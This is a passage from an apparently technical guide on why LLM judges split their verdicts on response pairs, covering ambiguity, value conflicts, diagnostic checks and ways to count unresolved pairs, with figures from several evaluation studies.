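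Chance slightly inflates the between-readings part, just as it inflates the apparent effect of wording. With two readings and 20 votes for each, this part averages about 0.02 bits even when the reading has no effect on the verdict, so only a value well above that is evidence of an effect.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the between-readings part could identify ambiguous inputs. They collected ten answers per input from GPT-3.5 on two datasets, one with ambiguous questions and one with ambiguous instructions. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one. Guessing would give 50%.

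| Score | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, original input | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Between readings, model-written clarifications | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Between readings, the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

Total entropy barely detected ambiguous questions, which is more evidence that a split alone is a poor sign of ambiguity. The method worked much better with the datasets' own clarifications than with those the model generated, so finding the right interpretations seems to be the hardest step. The experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, to answer questions rather than judge responses. The same calculation applies equally well to a judge's votes, but the detection rates can't be assumed to be the same.

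### Why the test needs a control

An added sentence might make the judge more decided even if it resolves no ambiguity. Malaviya and colleagues' main experiment, which did use pairwise judging, gives a reason to worry about this. Five judge models compared responses from three pairs of models to the 1,881 underspecified queries. They judged the same responses twice, once with the query alone and once with an invented context of about nine follow-up questions and answers. Agreement is the average share of verdicts that match the majority, excluding ties.

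| Models compared | Judges' agreement, no context | With context | Judges' ties, no context | With context | Human ties, no context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 7.1% | 13.3% |

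Context made the judges agree more and changed the overall winner in all three comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o 53% to 39% without context but lost 46% to 54% with it. This suggests that the missing details were affecting the verdicts.

But the judges also almost stopped calling ties, while human ties became more common in two of the three comparisons. None of the human majorities reversed, although the human sample was much smaller, at 100 queries per comparison. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the judges check each response against the listed requirements, which magnifies small differences. For example, a response that meets six requirements would beat one that meets five, even if a person would find them equally useful. Without a control, the experiment can't separate the agreement gained by resolving ambiguity from the agreement gained by giving the judges a checklist.

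Judges can also agree more just because their rubrics have the same structure. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), a study of three judges and 105,600 evaluations, sharing a rubric structure alone restored 62% of the judges' total agreement.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges from three companies scored responses against a rubric. An editor model then rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. In a control condition, it made the same edits to an equal number of other, randomly chosen parts. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control. The random edits did not raise agreement, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed parts.

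The edits had no clear effect on the other two datasets. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with expert ratings did not improve (estimated change of −0.007). The clarified rubric may have led the judges to share a reading that differed from the experts'. A developer who clarifies an instruction needs to check that the new wording expresses what they want, because greater agreement among the judges doesn't establish that.

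For a single pair, the control can be one irrelevant sentence about as long as the real clarifications. It should favor neither response. For the summaries, it might be "The user received this report on a Tuesday."

| "In three sentences" (A to B) | "Covering every finding" (A to B) | Irrelevant sentence (A to B) | Most likely reading of the 11 to 9 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 0 to 20 | About 11 to 9 | The winner depends on what the prompt leaves out |
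| 20 to 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 to 0 | The missing detail matters, but any added sentence can also remove the split |
| 20 to 0 | 20 to 0 | 20 to 0 | The judge becomes more decided whatever the sentence says |
| About 11 to 9 | About 11 to 9 | About 11 to 9 | The length of the summary is not the cause; test for a near-tie |

Even the first row doesn't entirely rule out a near-tie. Suppose the judge interpreted the prompt in every run as asking for a summary of moderate length, and A was too short and B too long by about the same amount. Adding "in three sentences" would still give A every vote, because it adds a requirement that only A meets. A developer could make almost any close pair look ambiguous by inventing requirements that suit one response or the other, so it helps to write the readings before seeing the responses and to include only those a user might plausibly have meant.

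The explanations from the original runs can help with the remaining doubt. If the explanations for choosing A point to the user's request for a summary, and those for choosing B point to missing findings, the model probably interpreted the prompt differently across runs. If most explanations describe the responses as about equally good, a near-tie is more likely. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) proposes something similar for question answering, inferring the source of uncertainty from the spread of answers without changing the question. Written explanations may contain enough information to do this for verdicts, unlike a tally of As and Bs. They are imperfect evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

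### Judges that settle on one reading

If the judge always takes "summarise" to mean "be brief", it will vote 20 to 0 for A, and a reader won't be able to tell from the vote that the prompt was ambiguous. The clarification test can still reveal the ambiguity. If clarifying the prompt with "covering every finding" reverses the vote to 0 to 20, the original verdict depended on an assumption that the judge made in every run.

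Judges often seem to settle on one answer where people disagree. Gemma 3 27B's labels almost never changed between identical runs on texts that divided people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges tend to favour the majority's choice instead of calling a tie on pairs where people's preferences diverge. Allowing ties is therefore not enough to make a judge report that a prompt has two reasonable readings.

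A developer could ask the model directly whether the prompt is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), most models recognised a good share of ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, but they were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones, which leads to many false alarms. If 20 of 100 prompts were ambiguous, and the model flagged 14 of them along with half of the 80 clear ones, only 14 of its 54 flags (26%) would be right. The model's answer can help a developer decide which pairs to test, but it isn't reliable enough to diagnose ambiguity.

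Features of the text are even less help in predicting disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested six, including rare words, negation and unclear pronouns, and the only significant result was that humans disagreed more about longer texts. Ambiguity seems to depend on how a text fits the rules of the task. For example, a speech that thanks a colleague for "such an effective campaign" is easy to understand, but a coder still has to decide whether ordinary parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric.

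A developer who checks a random sample of unanimous pairs should therefore include the clarification test. With ten runs for each of the two readings and ten for a control, the test takes 30 calls per pair, or 1,500 calls for 50 pairs.

Ambiguous pairs also need more than one reference label. If the human raters wanted a short summary and the judge assumed a long one, a single label would count the judge's verdict as an error, although both readings were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several correct ratings. For the summary pair, the developer could label A as better for the three-sentence prompt and B as better for the full-coverage prompt, and score the judge on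 each version.

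## Splits that come from a conflict of values, and conflicts that produce no split

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the opening chapter of a novel and writes, "I've never shown my writing to anyone. I want your real opinion, and I want to keep going." In response A, the chatbot calls the plot slow and the dialogue stiff, and recommends a complete rewrite. In response B, it praises the best scene and suggests one change to the dialogue. Neither response contains anything false. A judge compares them 20 times, 10 in each order, and its verdicts split 10 to 10.

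With the report summaries, the judge didn't know how long a summary the user wanted. This user has explained what they want, but A serves one part of the request better and B serves the other. Two people could agree about the chapter, the user and the likely effect of each response, and still disagree about which response is better because one puts honesty first and the other encouragement. A value conflict is a disagreement like this one, which remains after every fact about the request is settled.

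It isn't always easy to tell a split caused by a value conflict from one caused by ambiguity. If the user had only asked "What do you think?", part of the disagreement would be about what they wanted to hear. It makes sense to run the clarification test first and look for a value conflict only if the split remains.

### Ranking the values

The simplest way to test whether a split comes from a conflict of values is to tell the judge which value has priority and run it again. The developer keeps the prompt and both responses the same, adds "If honesty and encouragement conflict, put honesty first" to the grading instruction, and then tries the opposite ranking. If a 10–10 split becomes 20–0 under one ranking and 0–20 under the other, the better response depends on the ranking.

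This does not prove that the original split came from the conflict, because a judge that follows instructions will obey a ranking whatever caused its earlier split. A simple model makes the problem clearer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, predict a judge's verdicts from the qualities it sees in the two responses:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + Σ w_k d_k),

where σ is the logistic function, d_k is 1 if A has more of quality k, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither clearly does, w_k is the weight the judge gives that quality, and b is a constant. For the novel, with b = 0 and only two qualities, the log-odds of A are the weight of honesty minus the weight of encouragement. They are zero if both weights are 3, and also if both are 0.2. The table shows how often each judge would pick the more honest response, assuming that the ranking adds 4 to the weight of honesty.

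| Pair and instruction | Both weights 3 | Both weights 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair, no ranking | 50% | 50% |
| Original pair, honesty ranked first | 98% | 98% |
| Pair that differs only in honesty, no ranking | 95% | 55% |

A judge with weights of 3 has a real conflict, while a judge with weights of 0.2 barely responds to either value and chooses almost at random. The ranking test gives the same result for both. The developer can distinguish them by testing pairs that differ in only one of the two values. For honesty, the developer could compare B with a copy that is just as warm but hides the problem with the dialogue. If the judge has a clear preference on a pair for each value but still splits on the original pair, a value conflict is a much better explanation.

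As Cao and colleagues point out, a rubric that lists criteria without ranking them leaves the judge to settle conflicts between them. When they gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric with six criteria, its agreement with the reference labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but its estimated weights on the criteria moved further from the ones that best fitted those labels. Higher agreement with the labels is therefore weak evidence that the judge weighs the values as the developer intended.

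### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences*, released in 2024 and published at ICML in 2025, has the most direct evidence on how language model judges handle response pairs that people disagree about. It uses two existing datasets and, unusually, the individual votes behind their labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response separately.

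The researchers counted a pair as divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, which makes these pairs quite different from near-ties.

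After developing a list of ten causes, three of the researchers labelled 50 more divisive pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
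| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only a minority of these disagreements are value conflicts in the strict sense. Many disagreements about length or complexity would probably disappear if the annotators knew how much detail the user wanted or how much the user already knew. The clearest value conflicts concern refusals, where helping the user competes with preventing harm. They are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset of harmful requests, and rare in HelpSteer2. The share of value conflicts in a developer's own data will depend heavily on what their users ask.

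The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes afterwards by reading the responses. They could find a reasonable ground for preferring each response, but couldn't know whether it was the annotator's actual reason. Nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair twice, so some of the disagreement may be carelessness.

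### A winner on divisive pairs

The researchers then ran a judge on both datasets with the Arena-Hard prompt, which allows ties. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

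On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It did call ties, far more often on pairs that most annotators considered equal. Its verdicts apparently reflected whether two responses were about equally good, but not whether people had strong and opposite views about them.

The HelpSteer2 results are less clear. The judge named a winner somewhat less often on divisive pairs, but the difference disappeared when preferences were strong on both sides. If the researchers ran the judge only on the 500 test pairs they set aside from each dataset, about 120 of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive, and a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

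If the MultiPref rates hold for the whole dataset, the annotators were divided on about two in five of the pairs for which the judge named a winner. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not identify those pairs.

The results identify the judge by its prompt rather than by model name. The model is probably from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication with judges from 2025 or 2026. The experiment records whether the judge named a winner but not how its votes divided over repeated runs, so some of those winners might have changed on a second call.

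Even so, a 20 to 0 vote does not show that people would agree. A judge that consistently puts honesty first will pick the candid reply to the novelist every time, however many readers would choose the encouraging one. To find out whether people disagree about such a pair, a developer needs votes from several people, because a single human label per pair can't show disagreement either.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

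A judge that always settles a conflict the same way also favours models that settle it that way. *Diverging Preferences* compared responses that complied with responses that refused on the divisive MultiPref pairs with harmful prompts. The complying response won 68% of the comparisons, lost 18% and tied the rest. A model trained to refuse whenever a substantial minority of people think it should will lose most of these comparisons, even if it follows that policy perfectly.

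When both responses refused, the judge had strong preferences about how they did it.

| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

Offering help is easy to defend as an improvement, but criticising the user is more questionable, and this judge would give poor marks to the short, neutral refusals a developer might want. The features may also occur together, so the table doesn't show which one caused the judge's preference.

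A judge also gave lower scores to responses that asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt. They averaged 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that answered several interpretations. These were different responses from three models, so length or quality could explain part of the gap. Both strategies are reasonable, and which is better depends on whether the user would rather answer a question or read a longer reply.

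### Reward models that predict disagreement

Collecting several human votes on every pair is expensive, so the researchers trained reward models to predict which pairs would divide people. A standard reward model gives each response a single score. On pairs that divide people, the gap between the two scores was about as wide as on pairs where people agree, even when the training data included every annotator's vote.

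The alternative is to predict a distribution of scores. One version gives response A a mean μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and likewise for B. The measure

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

is low when the means are close or the spreads are wide, so a low value suggests a divisive pair. The researchers chose λ on separate data. Another version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and looks for responses likely to get both a 1 and a 5.

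The table shows how well each model picked the response that people preferred and how well it detected strongly divisive pairs. As with ambiguous inputs, detection is measured by AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Reward model | MultiPref: preference | Detection | HelpSteer2: preference | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score (Bradley-Terry, majority labels) | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
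| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

Predicting the spread did not reduce preference accuracy, but the detection of divisive pairs is still weak. A model with an AUROC of 61.5% ranks a divisive pair above one that people agree on only about three times in five. It can help a developer choose which pairs to show to several people, but it can't replace their votes.

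The most extreme predictions were more useful. The researchers used the last model in the table to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and 8 were underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. In six of the underspecified cases, a model asked for clarification, and it lost five of them. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer, but a developer who cares about refusals would still have to test for them separately.

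### Questions without a consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which disagreement is expected. Their benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where human votes were available, they generally kept questions on which no answer got more than 70% of the vote.

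For each question, a model wrote a short argument for each side, and another copy of that model judged the arguments. The pairwise judge could call a tie, and the pointwise judge scored from 0 to 10. Each judged every question three times at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers also asked the models the questions directly and allowed "debatable" or a similar answer. The table shows the share of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

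| Model | Answering directly | Pointwise judge: equal scores | Pairwise judge: ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% |

Pairwise judges declared ties less often than pointwise judges gave equal scores in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku on social norms from different countries, such as giving gifts with both hands or only the right hand. It declared ties 3% of the time as a pairwise judge and gave equal scores 83% of the time as a pointwise judge. Both exceptions were for GPT-4o, on matters of taste and on one set of moral dilemmas.

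The contrast overstates how opinionated pairwise judges are. Pointwise judges tend to use few values, so some of the equal scores are probably accidental. A pairwise judge also has to pick the better-written argument, and it can pick the argument for live music without preferring live music. Position bias could explain some of the winners too. The researchers reversed the order on half of the questions but showed each pair in only one order, so a judge that always picked the first argument would have had no ties.

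On the moral, causal and language questions with recorded human votes, the judges with the most consistent verdicts were the worst at matching the spread of human answers. This fits the idea that a judge's unanimous verdicts can hide disagreement among people, although three runs per question give only a rough estimate of how often a judge would choose each answer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

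Radharapu and colleagues also warn that a tie is not always the right verdict when people disagree. One of their questions is whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. Many people disagree about the answer, but a developer may still want a model to follow the historical evidence.

### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on the winner

Cao and colleagues tested newer models and asked where disagreement arises. Two judges might, for example, disagree about which response is clearer, or agree on that but weigh clarity differently. The researchers had 21 models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Kimi K3, compare 50,013 response pairs both overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy.

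They also gave seven people 23 pairs, 21 of which had divided the models. On those 21 pairs, two people picked the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed 92.8% of the time about which response had more of a given quality.

In one of these pairs, someone asks whether to buy a tilt-head or bowl-lift stand mixer. Response A takes two sentences to recommend the bowl-lift, on the grounds that it is sturdier. Response B recommends the tilt-head and tells a funny story about getting buttercream on one's wrist. All seven people found A more concise and B more vivid and better at storytelling. Three preferred A, three preferred B and one didn't choose. The 21 models split 10 to 11. The people had all read the responses correctly but differed in how much they valued brevity and liveliness.

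The pattern was similar across the full collection. With two small models excluded for severe position bias, two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. That figure covers only the 22% of comparisons in which each judge's answer was clear and stayed the same in both orders, so it leaves out the hardest ones. Agreement falls to 69.5% with a single reading in one order, which is how the judges gave their overall verdicts. When unclear answers are counted as a third category, the judges agreed less on qualities (average kappa 0.43) than on winners (0.49).

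Agreement was also lower on some important qualities. Judges that picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of cases, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Some of their disagreements are therefore about facts, and a developer who attributes every split to values would miss them. The human figures also need caution, because the researchers picked pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only two or three qualities for each.

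The estimated weights help explain why one judge can be unanimous on a question that divides others. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from two separate halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. Between different judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave instruction-following more weight than correctness. Each model seems to have fairly stable priorities, so a value conflict may be more likely to divide a panel of different judges than the repeated runs of one judge. The study can't confirm this directly, because each judge gave only one overall verdict per pair.

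People were evenly split or one vote apart on the mixer pair and on pairs about setting a reminder, using up bananas and drafting a business agreement. The 21 models gave 84 overall verdicts on these four pairs and picked a winner every time. Four selected pairs are far too few to replicate *Diverging Preferences*, but they give no sign that model judges in 2026 have started calling ties when people disagree.

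### When the written standard leaves the conflict open

AI companies can settle some value conflicts in the long documents they publish about how their models should behave, and judges often apply these documents when producing training data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases that such documents do not settle. They compared responses from different models, not repeated verdicts by one judge.

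The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote user requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict, along with two variants in which the user already leaned towards one side. After the researchers removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained. In one, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The request is clear, but following it conflicts with giving sound business advice.

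Twelve models responded to each scenario. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed all twelve responses on it. With r_i the score of model i, the disagreement in a scenario is

D = max over the two values of SD(r_1, …, r_12),

where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers treated a D of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more.

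Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked responses from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge read the full document and voted on whether each response complied. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they behaved alike and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a failure by all five models as a sign of a problem in the document, since a consistent set of rules should allow at least one of several very different responses. In one of their examples, the model must assume that users have good intentions, but another rule restricts dangerous information. When a request has a plausible research purpose, both helping and refusing can break a rule. In another example, the rules require an objective point of view on whether a company should charge less in poorer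 regions, but don't specify what objectivity means when the question is partly about fairness.

The document can also be too general to separate good responses from mediocre ones. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused and every response passed. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and others offered no alternative. A judge using only this document would have no rule for choosing between them and might well split its votes.

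Still, disagreement is a weak sign of a defect in any one scenario. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one model passed in about 90% of cases. When all five fail, the cause could be the models rather than the rules.

Any two of the judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, with an overall kappa of 0.42. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The document asks for factual accuracy but does not specify whether an omission counts as inaccurate. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to differences in interpretation like this one, but Claude 4 Sonnet also flagged more responses overall (48%, compared with about 36% for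 each of the others), so some of the disagreement may be due to its strictness.

### Reasonable disagreement or an unsettled standard

When a judge splits 10 to 10 over the replies to the novelist, the split may reflect a disagreement among people. Many thoughtful readers would choose the candid reply and many the encouraging one, so a 20 to 0 vote for either would misrepresent them. If the split does reflect that disagreement, it is useful information, and a developer could preserve it by training a model on the vote shares instead of a single winner.

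A split could also mean that the judge has no settled standard. If it puts honesty first in one run and encouragement first in the next, two writers who send the same chapter could get opposite treatment for no reason anyone could explain. People who disagree about which value should come first can still expect a judge to apply one ranking consistently.

The evidence doesn't support treating a judge's vote share as a poll of human opinion. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* was just as decisive on MultiPref pairs that divided people as on pairs they agreed about, and most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues reran gave little or no sign of human disagreement. Models can also split on pairs where people agree. In one *JudgeProfile* pair, a user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi. The 21 models split 12 to 9 in favour of a reply that corrects the user, while all six people who chose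 a winner preferred the reply that plays along.

Which reading matters more depends on what the judge is used for. If it stands in for users, a split is correct if it matches a real division among them, which the developer can check by collecting several human votes on each pair in a sample. If it enforces a policy, such as when to refuse a dangerous request, a split is a fault in the judge or the policy. The ranking test can help locate the fault. If the policy already ranks the two values and the judge still splits, the judge is failing to apply it. If the policy doesn't rank them and stating a ranking makes the votes unanimous, the developer has to decide which value comes first, because more runs won't settle that.

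## What to do with a split verdict

When a judge splits its votes on a pair, the developer can look for the cause, decide how to count the pair, or pass it to a better judge. Looking for the cause should come first, because the cause affects the other two decisions and the early checks take little effort.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

In an invented example, a user writes, "A report went out with a wrong figure in it. My colleague Sam made the mistake, but both our names are on the report. Our manager has asked me how it happened. Draft my reply." Both responses give the correction. Response A explains that Sam entered the wrong figure, while Response B says "we missed an error" and doesn't mention Sam. The judge picks Response A in 6 of 10 runs.

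The table takes this pair through seven checks. All the results are invented, and each vote gives A's count first.

| Check | Result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate the votes by order | A shown first: 3 to 2. B shown first: 3 to 2 | None |
| Add ten runs | 11 to 9 in total | 10 calls |
| Score each response separately, ten times | Overall: 7.6 and 7.5. Openness: 9.1 and 5.2. Loyalty: 4.6 and 8.8 | 20 calls |
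| Clarify the request | "Nobody used the figure": 5 to 5. "The figure cost us a client": 6 to 4 | 20 calls |
| Rank the values | Openness first: 10 to 0. Loyalty first: 0 to 10 | 20 calls |
| Ask another judge | 1 to 9 | 10 calls |
| Ask people | 7 to 5 | 12 human votes |

The order of the responses makes no difference here. If the judge had picked whichever response came first in all ten runs, the split would have come from position bias, and the developer could have stopped after tabulating the votes.

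After ten more runs, the vote is 11 to 9 in favor of A. To meet the earlier stopping rule of 28 votes out of 40, A needs at least 17 of the next 20. A judge that picks A 55% of the time would give A that many votes about once in 200 tries, so looking for the cause of the split makes more sense than adding runs.

The overall scores are almost equal, which on its own would suggest a near-tie. But the scores for openness and loyalty, two qualities that kept coming up in the judge's explanations, are far apart. If those scores had also been close, and the judge had passed a test on a control pair with a known difference, the developer could have recorded a near-tie and stopped.

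A value conflict is the best explanation for the split, because ranking the values changes the vote and there are large gaps in openness and loyalty. The changed vote is weak evidence by itself, since the model may only be obeying the ranking. The clarifications barely change the vote, so the seriousness of the mistake doesn't explain why the runs disagree.

A developer enforcing a policy should stop here, decide which value comes first and add the ranking to the judge's instruction. The last two checks are for a developer who wants to know what users would prefer. The second judge's 1 to 9 vote doesn't answer that question, since that judge may give loyalty more weight. Twelve people are too few to establish which response most users prefer, but their 7 to 5 vote makes a near-consensus among users very unlikely. The developer can stop and record the pair as unresolved, since more human votes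 would measure the division more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

Most pairs need only a few of these checks. The next table gives the usual stopping points.

| Pattern of votes | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1, with the dissent in either order | Sampling noise | Accept the majority |
| Unanimous in each order, for opposite responses | Position bias | Ignore the votes and use another judge |
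| Split in both orders, with close scores overall and on each quality | Near-tie | Record a tie |
| Split on the pair and on a control with a known winner | The judge can't detect the difference | Use another judge or a person |
| Different clarifications produce opposite winners | Underspecified prompt | Judge each reading separately |
| Clarifications change little, but ranking the values reverses the winner | Value conflict | Set a ranking or collect human votes |
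| One judge unanimous for A, another for B | A stable error or different priorities | Check the facts, then ask people |

### Counting the splits

Suppose a developer compares models X and Y on 100 pairs. X wins 50, Y wins 30, and 20 remain unresolved. X's win rate depends on how the developer records those 20.

| Method | Treatment of the 20 splits | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner | X leads 12 and Y leads 8 | 62% |
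| Tie | Each counts as half a win | 60% |
| Fractional win | Each counts as X's vote share, which averages 0.52 | 60.4% |
| Exclusion | Dropped, leaving 80 pairs | 62.5% |
| Left open | All could go to Y, or all to X | 50% to 70% |

Using the majority winner is reasonable for a 9 to 1 vote, but it gives an 11 to 9 vote the same weight as a unanimous one. Counting splits as ties is right for near-ties, but for other splits it records the responses as equal when the winner is only unknown. Recording each response's share of the votes as a fractional win keeps more information, but the shares depend on the judge's temperature and reproduce any bias in its votes.

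Leaving the splits open requires no assumption about who should have won them. Nakamura and colleagues propose this method for text classification, where the aim is to estimate what share of texts belongs to a category. They first count every ambiguous text as outside the category, then count every one as inside it. Applied to pairs, let Y_i be 1 if X wins pair i and 0 if it loses, and let A_i be 1 if the pair is unresolved. X's win rate then lies between

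(1/N) Σ (1 − A_i)Y_i and (1/N) Σ [(1 − A_i)Y_i + A_i].

In the example, the bounds are 50/100 and 70/100. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of unresolved pairs. These bounds don't include the uncertainty from having only 100 prompts. Using the lower end of a 95% interval around 50% and the upper end of one around 70% widens the range to about 40% to 78%.

Knowing why the verdicts split can narrow the bounds. If 12 of the 20 splits are near-ties, they can count as half a win each, leaving only the other 8 undecided. X's win rate then lies between 56% and 64%.

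The basic method assumes that the verdicts on resolved pairs are correct. It also depends on identifying the unresolved pairs. Marking a clear pair as unresolved only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an unresolved pair can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend marking an item as ambiguous whenever the reviewer can't rule out a defensible alternative.

Reviewing every pair would be expensive, so one approach uses disagreement between models as a first estimate of how many pairs are unresolved, then corrects it with a random sample. Suppose a single judge, run repeatedly, splits on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and a person reviews 100 pairs chosen at random. Of the 20 splits in the sample, 5 have a clear winner. Of the 80 unanimous pairs, 8 have two defensible answers. Each reviewed pair represents ten, so the corrected number of unresolved pairs is 200 + 10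 × (8 − 5) = 230. The correction is especially important with only one judge, because repeated runs of one model often agree on ambiguous pairs where several models would disagree.

### How exclusion can mislead

Dropping split verdicts hides how much the developer doesn't know. If X wins 25 pairs, Y wins 15 and 60 are split, dropping the splits gives X a win rate of 62.5%. Counting each split as half a win gives 55%. The rate could be as low as 25% if every split went to Y, or as high as 85% if every split went to X.

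Excluding splits can also favour one model. Suppose careful human raters settle the original 20 splits and prefer Y on 14 of them. X's win rate is then 56%, so exclusion overstated it by 6.5 points. This could happen if X's advantages were obvious but Y's were subtle and the judge detected them only in some runs.

Excluding split pairs changes what the win rate measures, even when it favours neither model. Splits are more common on close or ambiguous pairs, so the remaining 80 overrepresent prompts with an obvious winner. A developer can report the result for those 80, but should describe it as a win rate on resolved pairs and give the number excluded.

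### Accepting only confident verdicts

A developer can send a split verdict to a stronger judge or a person instead of counting it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge decides each pair if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, and the system abstains if the last judge isn't confident enough either.

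They measure confidence with "simulated annotators". The judge sees a few example pairs labelled by one human annotator and predicts which response that annotator would choose. The procedure repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five in total, and averages the probabilities:

c(x) = max_y (1/N) Σ_j p(y | x, examples from annotator j).

If four simulated annotators give A a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.4, the confidence in A is the average, 0.8. Each call uses different examples, so the method is closer to varying the prompt than to repeating the same call.

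On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 for ordinary token probabilities to 0.095. However, using examples with random labels also reduced it, to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require real annotators' preferences, and may have come from averaging over different prompts.

The developer then sets a confidence threshold using about 500 pairs with human labels. Suppose the developer wants the judge to disagree with people on at most 10% of accepted pairs, and wants the procedure to meet that limit at least 90% of the time. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the accepted pairs and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate.

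| Pairs above the threshold | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% | Fail |

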